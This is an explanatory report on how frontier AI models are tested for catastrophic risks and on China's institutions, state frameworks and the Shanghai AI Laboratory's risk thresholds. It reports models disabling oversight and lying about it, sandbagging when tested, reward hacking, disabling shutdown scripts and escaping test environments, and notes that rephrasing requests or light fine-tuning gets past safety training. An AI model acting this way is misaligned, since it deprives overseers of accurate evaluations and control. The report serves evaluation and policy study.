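# China's technical capacity to evaluate frontier and catastrophic AI risks

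## What does testing an AI model for catastrophic risk involve?

Testing an AI model for catastrophic risk means finding out by experiment whether it could help people do harm on a very large scale, or could itself act in ways that nobody can readily correct or stop. The main risks are cyberattacks on important systems, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human oversight. The models tested are frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability available at the time. Developers test their own models. Government institutes, universities and independent groups also test them, which is called third-party evaluation. Chinese laboratories and universities also do this work, and how well they can do it matters for the safety of Chinese models and for any arrangement under which countries check one another's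 results.

The methods borrow from computer security and from older safety-critical industries such as nuclear power and aviation, but the field does not yet have a standard test like the crash test for cars. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) found that good, widely adopted assessments are scarce and that existing ones vary widely in rigour and reproducibility. Readers therefore need to know how testers obtained a result in order to interpret it.

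### Capability, propensity and safeguards

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that would enable severe harm. In 2025 the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published results from testing two commercial models on tasks that a system would have to master to copy itself onto new computers without help. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the models did well at obtaining computing power but performed less consistently on the other tasks.

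A propensity evaluation tests whether a model tends to behave harmfully, regardless of how capable it is. In one laboratory experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs". Models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and, when confronted, made false statements about what they had done.

Tests of safeguards measure how hard it is to get past a model's training to refuse harmful requests and the guardrails around the model, such as filters on its inputs and outputs. Much of this work is red-teaming, in which testers try to make the model misbehave to find weaknesses before others do. Researchers have sometimes got past refusal training just by putting a harmful request into the past tense.

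A model can have both a dangerous capability and a good safeguard, for example if it can write working attack code but refuses every request for it. If the developer releases it as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify, users can remove the safeguard and keep the capability. Bengio and colleagues add that loss of control also depends on whether the people who deploy a model give it the access and permissions to do damage. Testing the model alone cannot determine this.

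### From a threat to a published result

An evaluation begins by describing who would do the harm, what steps they would take, and where a model would make a difference. Ziosi and colleagues describe a simple case in which a moderately resourced criminal group wants to attack small and medium-sized businesses with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The group uses AI to harvest email addresses, write the ransomware and compose convincing phishing messages. Each step takes less time and expertise with AI, so attacks become more frequent and succeed more often.

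Uplift, the extra ability a person gains from using a model, depends heavily on which step of an attack the model helps with, so evaluators look for the bottleneck. Suppose an attack has four independent steps, which an unaided group completes with chances of 90, 80, 20 and 90 per cent (the figures are invented). The whole attack then succeeds about 13 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.9). A model that raises the chance of completing the hardest step from 20 to 60 per cent triples the overall chance to 39 per cent, whereas one that makes the first step certain raises it only to 14 per cent.

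Finding the hard step takes practitioners, such as working security specialists or virologists. Governments keep secret some of the weapons information they would need. In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 began a classified evaluation process for cyber risks. The process is still voluntary, contested and incomplete, according to *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, an analysis from the Asia Society, a New York policy and cultural organisation.

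Evaluators then turn the critical steps into tasks for a model. The cheapest tasks are multiple-choice questions, for example on laboratory methods. For a task closer to the ransomware case, evaluators would place the model in a copy of a small company's network and tell it to find a way in. Programmers and subject experts have to work together to write such tasks, confirm that a solution exists and set the marking rules. Tests in weapons-related fields can themselves be hazardous because they may require prompting the model to carry out parts of weapons development, so testers need either harmless substitutes for the real task or secure storage for the answers. In UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), France's national evaluation institute recommends starting with light tests and going deeper only where they show a signal.

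A model's response to a plain question often falls well short of what it can do. Elicitation means drawing out its full ability with better prompts, tools, more computing time, further training, or scaffolding (software around the model that lets it plan, act and retry). The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers who sign it to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation and to match the capabilities of people who might misuse the model, according to *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison of eight developers by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit.

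A model's measured success rate can depend on how many attempts it gets. A model that solves a task on 20 per cent of single tries has a 67 per cent chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of solving it at least once in five independent tries. The higher figure is the relevant one for an attacker who can check each answer and try again. The Future of Life Institute found results in this five-try form, which testers call "pass@5", among developers' published tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

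Elicitation takes engineers' time and a good deal of computing power, and it depends on how much access evaluators have to the model. In black-box testing, they work through the model's ordinary interface and can vary prompts and tools, but they cannot inspect its internal workings. Ziosi and colleagues judge black-box testing insufficient for a rigorous safety assessment and cite studies in which it missed risks. Deeper access requires either an open-weight model or a developer willing to grant it.

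Tests in which a model acts, by running code or attacking a dummy target, should take place in a sandbox, an isolated set of computers with no connection to the outside world or only a restricted and monitored one. Building and maintaining a sandbox takes infrastructure engineers and security staff. Where a model's parameters are a trade secret, the facility also has to protect the developer. One proposal is a secure enclave, a protected computing environment in which outsiders can examine the model without being able to copy it. Testers also have secrets to protect, including their test questions. According to Ziosi and colleagues, how to protect both parties at once remains largely unexplored.

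A model's score of 40 per cent is hard to interpret without knowing how people do on the same tasks, so evaluators establish a human baseline by recruiting professionals, and sometimes beginners, to attempt them. In an uplift study, some participants work with the model and others with ordinary means such as a search engine, and the testers compare how far each group gets. This is probably the most informative kind of test for misuse, but it is slow and expensive because it can need large numbers of qualified participants. Ziosi and colleagues found that evaluations with representative numbers of human participants were uncommon outside basic red-teaming, and that frontier companies often under-investigate direct uplift, including in offensive cyber work.

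The next step is to judge whether the test results cross a risk threshold. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, calls a capability "High" if it significantly increases existing routes to severe harm and "Critical" if it presents a meaningful risk of a qualitatively new route. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, sets yellow lines for early warning and red lines for intolerable risk. No formula determines whether a test score crosses one of these thresholds. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. This step requires little equipment, but it does require people who can weigh weak evidence from several disciplines and someone with the authority to act on it. At OpenAI, an internal group approves the threat models behind the thresholds, and *Evaluating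 AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that no third party validates them.

The last step in an evaluation is publishing the results. According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, government evaluators from ten jurisdictions broadly agree that a report should treat each evaluation separately, describe the elicitation, include estimates of uncertainty and let others replicate the result. They have not agreed on how much to withhold. Canada's institute favours maximum transparency, with exceptions for sensitive material such as weapons or cyber data sets and effective ways around safeguards. One report is also not enough, because under the European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), evaluation continues throughout a model's lifecycle and developers keep checking whether their safeguards work.

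### How scores mislead

A model that fails nearly every task in a cyber evaluation may be weak, or the evaluators may have tested it poorly. Evaluators can easily give a model less computing time, fewer attempts and poorer tools than its later users will have. The less skilled they are at drawing out a model's abilities, the safer it looks, so a reassuring result from an inexperienced team is weaker evidence than an alarming one.

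Refusals also lower scores. A model trained to refuse questions about pathogens will fail a biology test that it has the knowledge to pass. To measure the model's capability, testers need a version that does not refuse. A developer can supply one, or a competent team can make one by further training an open-weight model.

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is harder to deal with. It may change how the model behaves, though the term describes observable outputs and doesn't imply inner experience. In one experiment, researchers gave OpenAI's o3 model questions from a dangerous-capability test and told it that a high score might lead to the capability being removed. A sample of the model's written reasoning included the possibility that it was being tested and the option of failing deliberately, which evaluators call sandbagging. In other experiments, models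 scored lower than usual when the prompt linked high scores to restrictions on their deployment. Because the researchers gave the models a reason to underperform, the results show that sandbagging can happen but give little indication of how often it spoils an ordinary test. Training has so far reduced the behaviour but not eliminated it, and Bengio and colleagues warn that penalties can instead produce outputs that evade monitoring.

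Safeguard tests have a similar weakness. A red team's findings depend on its members, its instructions, the number of rounds of attack and the tools available, so a team that finds no way past the safeguards has not shown that none exists.

High scores can also be misleading. Test contamination occurs when a model's training data includes questions or answers from a test, so the model can recall an answer it could not have worked out. The risk grows with every test set that evaluators publish in full, which is one reason for the Canadian institute's exceptions to openness. A model can also pass by taking an unintended shortcut. Multiple-choice questions may contain cues that give the answer away, and an automatic marker may accept a program that satisfies the checks without doing the job, which researchers call reward hacking. Evaluators can catch some of these problems by reading transcripts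 of what the model did, but this takes skilled people's time. Even a high score achieved without contamination or shortcuts may not carry over to ordinary use. Bengio and colleagues cite a medical study in which models with strong benchmark results still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous responses across more than 300,000 real interactions.

### What counts as technical capacity

Technical capacity is the ability to carry out the steps above, from describing a threat to producing a result that others could check, and it comes in degrees. In July 2026 an international group of government institutes issued guidance on automated tests that use existing multiple-choice and open-ended questions. The Australian Government's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) excludes red-teaming, propensity evaluations, human uplift studies and agentic evaluations, in which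 a model acts over many steps. A small team with an ordinary account can run a public question set, but a credible uplift study in biology needs specialists, volunteers, secure premises and probably a government's help, and few organisations anywhere could run one.

An evaluation team can be highly skilled without being independent. Ziosi and colleagues recount that in many early "external" audits of AI systems, the developer chose the assessor, paid for the work and set its scope, and may have been able to block publication of bad results. Full independence also doesn't guarantee that a team has the skill to find anything. Publication is an incomplete guide to capacity, because a developer that releases no safety results may have tested nothing or may have tested thoroughly and kept the findings private. Outsiders can therefore treat sound published work as a minimum estimate of what a country's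 evaluators can do, but a lack of published work is very poor evidence that they can do little.

In joint testing, evaluators from several countries test the same models with agreed methods and compare results, so every participant needs the capacity to run the tests. China is not among the ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of national institutes. The network began with a mission statement published by the Government of Canada, *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), and the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced its current name. In February 2025 China launched a self-described counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, but the Asia Society judges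 that Beijing still has no body clearly empowered to evaluate frontier risks.

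## Who in China evaluates these risks, and what does the state ask for?

China has no single agency responsible for testing frontier models. A state-backed laboratory in Shanghai, several university groups, a few small independent organisations and the developers share the work. Older state institutes test software and online services for security and help write China's technical standards for AI. They have more official authority than the frontier testers but have published much less on catastrophic risk.

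Few figures are available for what any of these bodies spends on evaluation. For comparison, METR, an independent American evaluator, received about 71 million US dollars from foundations and individuals over six months, according to *瞒不住了！Claude逃出沙箱，GPT-6装乖被抓，顶尖学者纷纷警告* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元.

### Laboratories, universities and independent groups

The Shanghai AI Laboratory, which opened in 2020 with state backing, does the broadest testing. Since July 2025 it has published evaluations of cyberattack skills, biological and chemical knowledge, deception and self-replication, and it judges the results against the yellow and red lines in its own framework. It also trains large models, so it already employs engineers who can run them, modify them and build tools around them, which few purely academic groups do. It is close to the state and to the business of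 building models, so it is not an independent auditor in the strict sense.

Concordia AI is a social enterprise based in Beijing and Singapore and run by its founder, Brian Tse. Its main strengths are analysing risks and connecting Chinese researchers with foreign ones. It helped write the Shanghai framework, and in September 2026 it published a risk framework for open-weight models with the developer Zhipu, as 新智元 reports. It also runs existing benchmarks on many companies' models and publishes the results as monitoring reports. This takes fewer people and less equipment than building new experiments, so a small organisation can cover a whole industry. Working with Zhipu lets Concordia see how a developer operates internally, but it also makes Concordia somewhat less independent of the companies whose models it compares.

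Fangcun AI is a company that markets itself as independent of developers. Its chief scientist, Dong Yinpeng, is an assistant professor at Tsinghua University's College of AI in Beijing. On 26 October 2026, Fangcun published an assessment of a new DeepSeek model that covered 34 tests and seven Chinese and foreign models. Its testers had only public access. Most of the results that 新智元 reports come from propensity evaluations, such as whether a model breaks rules in a simulated office job when they prevent it from meeting its targets. These tests don't need virologists or secure premises, which probably helps explain why a young company could start with them.

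Fangcun's chief executive, Li Xiaojian, told the state-run Global Times that the need for third-party organisations grows as more developers enter the field. The argument is reasonable, though he has a commercial interest in it. Li also mentioned that open-weight models allow closer access. This helps any evaluator working in China, because so many of the leading Chinese models are open-weight.

The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance was founded in 2024 and is led by Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. It belongs to the capital's research system and has no national mandate to test companies' models, although its English abbreviation, Beijing-AISI, makes it look like a counterpart to the UK's AI Security Institute. It works on safety benchmarks and does research on ethics and governance.

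Tsinghua and Fudan stand out among the universities. Researchers at Fudan, in Shanghai, drew international attention with experiments on whether models could copy themselves. 机器之心's *AI失控能否被提前观测？* (2026) describes a framework for predicting loss-of-control behaviour, which a Tsinghua team proposed in July 2026. University groups can try methods that no regulator has asked for, and they publish quickly. But they are rarely required to repeat a test when the next model comes out, so their results soon become outdated.

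Developers have begun to hire for this work too. On 14 October 2026, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, announced an Alignment & Preparedness department within its Seed research group. According to 新智元, the job descriptions include promoting professional third-party testing and working with universities on frontier safety. These descriptions are evidence of ByteDance's plans, but published tests will be needed to show the department's abilities.

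### State testing and standards bodies

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute under the industry ministry, has run AI safety benchmarks since 2024. The early rounds mostly covered prohibited content, ethics and information leaks. CAICT's advantages are its size, its standing with companies and its regular rounds of testing.

TC260, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, brings organisations together to write standards and guidance. It is not a model-testing laboratory. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, oversees TC260. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the national computer emergency response centre, CNCERT-CC, is also under the CAC.

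TC260's *网络安全标准实践指南* (2026), a draft guide to the safe use of AI, shows which institutions the state turns to for technical advice. Its listed authors include CNCERT-CC, the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center, the industry ministry's Fifth Electronics Research Institute and the CAC's data and technology centre. They also include the Shanghai AI Innovation Center, which is closely tied to the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and companies such as Huawei, Alibaba Cloud, Ant Group and ByteDance's cloud business.

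This is a strong list for computer security. People who look for weaknesses in networks for a living have much of the skill needed to test whether a model can attack one. The named organisations include two banks and the health ministry's statistics centre but no biosecurity laboratory. That is unsurprising in a guide about ordinary applications, and it doesn't prove that the state lacks such expertise, but it suggests that the usual standards writers would need outside specialists to judge a biological uplift study.

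Officials acknowledge gaps in testing for problems more basic than whether a model could help to make a weapon. Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's data and technology centre, told the state broadcaster in September 2026 that regular professional testing was urgently needed for contaminated training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components and the strength of guardrails (央视新闻, *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面*, 2026).

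### The China AI Safety and Development Association

When the United Kingdom and the United States set up AI safety institutes, China had no obvious body to send to meetings with them. The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, took on that role. The most detailed account of it, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), describes a coalition of existing institutions whose main job is to represent China abroad and advise the government at home. Its Chinese name is closer to "research network", which is a fair description of how it works.

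Because the association was a network, the government did not have to choose one winner among competing institutions. The structure also gave a formal platform to people who already had influence. Singer and his co-authors name Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs; Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science; and Xue Lan, an adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet. The association's leaders credibly claimed government support, but its exact relationship with the government was unclear.

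In June 2025 Singer and colleagues found that the association did not appear to be structured for substantial domestic work such as testing frontier models independently. Several institutions in China's AI safety community can test models, and a network can in principle divide a testing programme among its members, but the association appeared to lack its own testing operation with the staff and computing power to run the same tests on every important model.

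There is no clear sign that this has changed. The Asia Society still saw this gap in 2026, though the association may have started to coordinate its members' tests privately. On this evidence, a foreign institute that wanted to run a joint test would go to the association for an introduction and to a laboratory such as Shanghai's for the experiment.

### Content-security testing

China has tested language models for prohibited content longer than for anything else. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* recounts that companies held back chatbots for months in 2023 while the CAC finished its rules on generative AI, then released several major products after the rules took effect that August. Under those rules, a company must carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities if its public service could shape opinion or mobilise people.

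TC260's 2024 technical requirements for generative AI services set out the tests behind a filing. They called for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and a separate set of questions that a model should refuse. The model had to refuse at least 95 per cent of the second set. The risks covered include content that threatens state security or violates "core socialist values", discrimination, and breaches of commercial secrecy or personal rights.

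A high score on such a test shows that a safeguard works against questions of a known type, but gives almost no information about dangerous capability. Some content-testing skills carry over to testing for catastrophic risk, such as writing prompts that get past a filter, keeping a question bank up to date and marking thousands of answers consistently. But experienced content testers have had less reason to learn how to build a sandbox, recruit human participants for an uplift study or get the best performance out of a model.

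The rules also omit some of the situations that matter most for catastrophic risk. They apply to services offered to the public in China, so they do not cover a developer that only trains a model or uses it internally.

Even so, the episode in 2023 shows that the CAC can make a whole industry wait for approval. The state has a working method for requiring tests before a product is released, but it has not yet used it for dangerous capabilities.

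### The AI Safety Governance Framework, 2024 to 2026

The clearest official statements on loss of control are in the AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260 has issued every September since 2024. *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) came out on 9 September with the stated aim of building agreement among governments, companies and researchers on how to prevent AI risks. It treats loss of control as a future possibility. According to CNA, it does not rule out that AI might one day acquire outside resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control.

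Version 2.0 followed on 15 September 2025. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) describes the main change as a move from a fixed list of risks to governance over a system's whole life, from development to use. The new version also included a more specific loss-of-control scenario, in which AI gathers resources, replicates itself and seeks power after a sudden and unexpectedly large leap in intelligence. It added a principle calling for "trusted application, preventing loss of control". According to CNA, an expert commentary on the CAC's website later linked this principle to risks that threaten human survival.

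TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, released on 14 September 2026, now covers reported incidents as well as hypothetical scenarios. It warns that models may take system permissions without authorisation, deceive their evaluators and hide their real abilities. An accompanying box cites industry reports that some models disabled the script meant to shut them down and that others deliberately performed worse once they had detected a test. It also cites models that broke out of a test environment to improve their scores and entered real systems outside. This closely resembles the intrusion by OpenAI's agents into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face two months before the framework's release.

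TC260 says in the box that this kind of behaviour calls into question whether safety tests work. Chinese officials have therefore acknowledged in writing the problem of evaluation awareness, which Western testers also struggle with. TC260 lists autonomous cyberattack as a separate risk, in which an agent with a legitimate task forms the intention to attack and carries it out. It warns in the preface that AI has begun to show signs of improving itself, and that its speed and direction may go beyond what people can foresee and control.

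The state's document is more tentative about how to respond to catastrophic risk. Its general principles call for active study of "consensus guidelines" for responding to it, but they set no level of capability at which a developer must stop or add protection. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's yellow and red lines go further on this point.

The framework also covers many concerns besides catastrophic risk. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean analysis, notes that it includes threats to ideological security, damage to cultural diversity and the supply-chain effects of foreign export controls. A company could put a lot of effort into following the framework and spend little of it on catastrophic risks.

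The most direct request for testing is in an appendix on agents, new in 2026, which calls for regular tests for potential loss-of-control risks, according to 新智元. The appendix also calls for organisations to give each agent its own identity and only the permissions it needs, have a person approve high-risk operations, and revoke the agent's credentials when it is retired, according to OhmyNews. These access and approval controls are sensible for software inside a business, but they do not measure what the underlying model could do if they failed.

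Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which helped compile version 3.0, told 央视新闻 that companies should assess themselves, third parties should verify the results, and regulators should review them and make spot checks. The plan gives outside evaluators a recognised role, but how much they could find would depend on their independence and access.

### Which duties are binding

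None of the three versions has the force of law. The Carnegie Endowment said so of version 2.0, while noting that it might preview future standards and possibly regulations. Wen Yuheng, a law professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, said the same of version 3.0 in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), and added that regulators may use it as a benchmark when they supervise products. Chinese companies therefore have good reason to take the framework seriously, even though skipping a test it recommends isn't in itself illegal.

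CNA describes the government's policy on AI agents, dated 8 May 2026, as rules that require developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and that name "operational loss of control" as a risk. *从《智能体新规》看AI智能体的风险防范与合规治理（上）*, an article by lawyers on Mondaq, classifies the same text as a policy document that signals where regulation is heading. The lawyers' reading is the better guide to its legal force. Their companion article, *从《智能体新规》看AI智能体的风险防范与合规治理（下）*, advises companies to red-team high-risk agents before launch and hold back any with unresolved problems, but presents this as good practice for clients.

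Outside testing is also optional. Chinese standards allow developers to commission third-party safety assessments and envisage outside bodies and security researchers auditing open models, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

As of autumn 2026, China appears to have no binding national rule requiring developers to test for dangerous capabilities once a model reaches a given level of ability. The European Union has rules of this general kind, which require model evaluation and adversarial testing for the most advanced general-purpose models, and its AI Office has had powers to enforce them since August 2026.

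OhmyNews explains the difference by saying that China regulates what AI does, while the American debate centres on how powerful a model is. This is broadly right about the agent policy but slightly oversimplifies the framework, in which TC260 asks for risks to be graded by the setting in which a system operates, its level of intelligence and the scale of its use. Capability is therefore already an official criterion, and a future rule could build on it without a change of principle.

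The most likely route to a legally binding testing requirement is a mandatory national standard for the safety of AI agents, which China has begun to draft. Tse told CNA that it would be the first of its kind in the world. If the drafters carry over the framework's call for regular loss-of-control testing, agent developers would have to run such tests by law. The requirement might still not cover a powerful model that its developer keeps for internal use, depending on how the standard defines an agent and whether it applies before a product reaches customers.

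## How does the Shanghai AI Laboratory framework set its risk thresholds?

The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework is a voluntary guide to when developers should add protections to a model and when they should stop working on it. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published version 1.0 in July 2025 and version 2.0 in July 2026. It is separate from TC260's similarly named AI Safety Governance Framework.

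The laboratory also publishes a technical report that applies the framework to existing models. The first edition, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), used version 1.0 of the framework. Version 1.5 of the report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), mainly added and upgraded tests.

### From identification to governance

The framework from the laboratory's safety group, AI45Lab, has six stages: identification, thresholds, analysis, evaluation, mitigation and governance. A developer first identifies how a model could cause harm, whether through misuse, accidents, loss of control or systemic risks, such as several AI agents colluding in fraud. The second stage uses two kinds of threshold. A red line is an outcome that the laboratory considers unacceptable. A yellow line is an early warning, which the laboratory describes as a concrete threat scenario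 that could contribute to such an outcome.

Analysis means gathering evidence on whether a model has crossed a yellow line. Developers should do this before they train a model, before they release it and while people are using it. Elsewhere in the field, "evaluation" means running tests, but this framework uses the word for the later decision to put the model in a green, yellow or red zone.

The zone determines what the developer should do next. A green-zone model can go into routine use with continuous monitoring. A yellow-zone model needs stronger protection and controlled deployment. For a red-zone model, the developer should suspend deployment, development or both until it has reduced the risk. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists the main yellow-zone measures in version 2.0 as checks on users' identities, limits on the model's inputs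 and outputs, and oversight of where and how people deploy it. Governance, the last stage, covers the risk committees, review boards and lines of responsibility that a company uses to make sure its staff carry out the other stages.

The principle behind the framework is the "AI-45° Law", which researchers at the laboratory proposed in 2024. On a chart with capability on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical axis, progress follows a 45-degree line when the two advance equally and falls below it when capability grows faster. Xinhua Silk Road's *"AI-45° Law" balances safety, performance for sustainable global AI development* (2025) presented the idea as a way to have both, which is probably easier to promote in China than a call to slow down.

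It is a principle rather than a scientific law, because capability and safety have no common unit and the angle of the path depends on the scales chosen for the chart. In 2025 the laboratory measured both, running 12 general benchmarks on 18 models and comparing the models' safety scores. It reported that newer models were gradually scoring worse on safety in cyber offence, persuasion and collusion, which is the kind of imbalance the principle is meant to prevent. But the principle doesn't specify how far safety can fall behind before a developer should stop, so the framework also needs red and yellow lines.

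### Environment, threat and capability

The framework uses E-T-C analysis to work out how a model could cause an unacceptable outcome, considering the deployment environment, the threat source and the enabling capability together. The deployment environment is the setting in which the model operates, including its users, the systems it connects to and the oversight available. The threat source is whatever could set off the harm, such as a criminal, a flaw from the model's training or an operator's mistake. The enabling capability is what the model must be able to do for the harm to happen if no safeguards have been added. Evaluators concentrate on bottleneck capabilities, like the hardest step in the four-step attack described earlier.

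The analysis accounts for the possibility that the same model is safe in a closed office system but dangerous with access to the open internet. It also makes the result harder for outsiders to check, because an evaluator with ordinary access can measure capability but often has to guess who will use the model and how closely the developer will monitor them.

In the open-weight framework, Tse and colleagues add a fourth dimension, societal resilience, meaning a society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. Resilience is higher where, for example, companies that make custom DNA screen their orders, or where people have learned to recognise disinformation. A model crosses a threshold when the other three dimensions together create more exposure than society can absorb. The comparison has no units, and Tse and colleagues ask for an overall judgement instead of a separate test for each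 dimension.

Including resilience is sensible, because a model that finds software flaws does less damage where defenders repair them quickly. It also means the threshold can move even if the model stays the same. People can freely share model weights across borders, so it is unclear whose resilience should count. A developer could judge its own country ready for a model that people will also download in places with much weaker defences.

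### What evaluators can measure

Version 2.0 includes red lines for cyber offence, biological and chemical threats, large-scale persuasion and harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Evaluators have to test the abilities that these unacceptable outcomes would require and then judge how close the model has come to a red line, because testing for the outcomes themselves would mean causing the harm.

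Cyber offence is the easiest area to measure because an exploit, meaning code that takes advantage of a weakness, either works or fails. The laboratory tests whether a model can go from analysing a weakness to producing a working exploit without human help. In simpler capture-the-flag exercises, which are just as easy to mark, the model has to get into a server and find a hidden piece of text. Evaluators still have to judge how closely the practice targets resemble defended networks and how many successes amount to a warning.

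For biological threats, the laboratory measures whether a model can find mistakes in experimental procedures, what it knows about hazardous biology and whether it refuses to share that knowledge. The scores are precise, but it is much less clear what score would mean that a model could really help someone build a weapon. The laboratory acknowledged this difficulty in 2025, when it said that it could not rule out that most models belonged in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks, but that any further claim would need detailed threat modelling.

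Persuasion tests measure how far opinions shift after a conversation with the model. The laboratory counts shifts in the opinions of other AI models as well as people. Opinions also shift after a fair and honest argument, so testers must judge whether the influence was hidden, unfair or against the person's interests. They must then decide whether an effect in one conversation would carry over to a whole population.

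Some loss-of-control tests have clear results. In a self-replication test, testers can check whether a complete working copy of the model is running on another machine. Deception is harder to establish. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* defines dishonesty as making statements that contradict the model's beliefs, with the intent that a person accept them as true. Testers can record contradictory statements, but they have to infer what the model believes and intends.

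### From a threat scenario to a zone

The following scenario is invented, but the tests and the 2025 result are real. A criminal group, the threat source, wants to cut off a city's water supply, which is the unacceptable outcome. In the yellow-line scenario, a model does the specialist work that the group can't do itself. In the deployment environment, the group uses the model through a paid interface, connects it to hacking tools and faces little monitoring. The group can already send phishing emails and buy stolen passwords, so the bottleneck capability is writing exploits for the water company's control software.

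Evaluators give the model capture-the-flag exercises and autonomous attack tasks. If it solves only the simple ones, the group still cannot get past the bottleneck and the model stays in the green zone. The laboratory got this result for every model it tested in July 2025, and its summary table gives each kind of cyber test two dots on a six-dot scale from green to red. A developer with this result can release the model and monitor its use.

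Suppose a later model writes working exploits for three of twenty realistic targets. An attacker may need only one way in, so even this low success rate would give the evaluators good reason to move the model to the yellow zone. The developer would then check who its users are, block suspicious requests and restrict the tools the model can use. If further tests showed that the model could carry out the whole attack and that an attacker could get round these measures, the model would belong in the red zone and the developer should suspend deployment.

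The score of three out of twenty doesn't determine any of this, since another team might reasonably act after one success or wait for five. If the developer later published the model's weights, the identity checks and filters would no longer protect anyone, and the team would have to classify the model again.

### Why open-weight models need lower triggers

Concordia AI wrote its open-weight framework with Zhipu (known abroad as Z.AI) to deal with this problem. The framework follows the same six stages and adopts the red and yellow lines of version 2.0. It applies only to open-weight models whose abilities in risky areas approach or match the frontier, so it does not affect most of the open-model community.

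A company that keeps its model's weights private can still release them later, but it can't undo a release. While it hosts the model itself, it can withdraw it, repair it for all users at once or close an abuser's account. It loses these powers once people have downloaded the weights. It can publish a corrected version, but users can choose to keep the old one.

The main protection left is the model's own safety training, which Tse and colleagues acknowledge is weak. They cite research in which a small number of harmful training examples undid it, and other work showing that an attacker can get the model to write those examples. Some of the best methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge failed after further training on as few as ten unrelated examples. Removing hazardous material from the training data beforehand lasts longer, because further training can't reactivate knowledge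 the model never learned. Even then, a user can supply the missing information through a document or a search tool.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory framework argues that an open-weight model should count as crossing a threshold at a lower level of capability than a hosted one. The developer of an open-weight model can't choose who uses it. Potential users range from ordinary people with off-the-shelf bypass tools to organisations with a developer's expertise and computing power. One skilled team can also strip out the safeguards and upload the modified model for less skilled people to download.

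Evaluators should therefore measure the most that a well-resourced attacker could get out of the weights by further training, since the model's behaviour at release sets only a lower limit. The recommended methods include simulating this kind of tampering and giving auditors full access to the model's weights and internal states. The recommendations do not specify how much lower the triggers should be, so two developers could both follow them and choose very different levels.

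The zones also have different consequences for open-weight models. In the green zone, the developer can publish the weights because the risk is acceptable even from modified versions. In the yellow zone, it should withhold full release and offer alternatives such as a hosted service or access for vetted researchers. In the red zone, it should suspend or postpone the release. If evaluators move a model to the red zone after its release, the developer can no longer suspend the release, and the response depends largely on hosting platforms and others who distribute or use the model.

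Z.AI took a staged approach when it released GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Vetted security partners tested the model first, wider access followed, and Z.AI published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations. A delay like this can give defenders time to prepare, but publishing the weights is as irreversible as any other open release.

The advice on marginal risk, meaning the danger that a release adds to what is already available, could weaken these precautions. Tse and colleagues recommend the most intensive testing, including third-party audits, for open models that exceed the best closed ones, and lighter measures for models well below them. The best closed models improve quickly, so a model well below them may still be dangerous. Each release also makes the next one seem to add less risk. Tse and colleagues recognise that small increases can add up and advise developers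 to review the trend periodically, but they do not set a limit on the total increase.

### Why the open-weight framework leaves out loss of control

The framework leaves loss of control out of its list of risks on the grounds that there is no substantial evidence that releasing a model's weights makes this risk worse than keeping the model closed. It commits to adding the risk if such evidence appears. There is some logic to this, since a model that tends to deceive its users may do so on its developer's computers as well as on anyone else's, in which case openness isn't the cause.

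The argument is weaker about what happens after something goes wrong because, as the paper explains, a developer cannot monitor, repair or recall a model after releasing its weights. The paper also cites evidence that ordinary further training can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards. The field has few tests, so a lack of evidence is a poor reason to assume that openness makes no difference.

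The framework's red zone still includes the loss-of-control red lines from version 2.0, so a model that crossed one should not be released. But the framework does not address how open weights might change that risk or whether they call for an earlier warning.

### Do the thresholds bind anyone?

One objection to the framework is that its thresholds are too loose to restrain a developer that wants to release a model, and the 2025 results support this. The laboratory placed most of the 18 models it evaluated in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation. Only five were proprietary, so anyone could already download at least five of the models in the yellow zone. The framework recommends controlled deployment for that zone, but this was no longer possible for those models.

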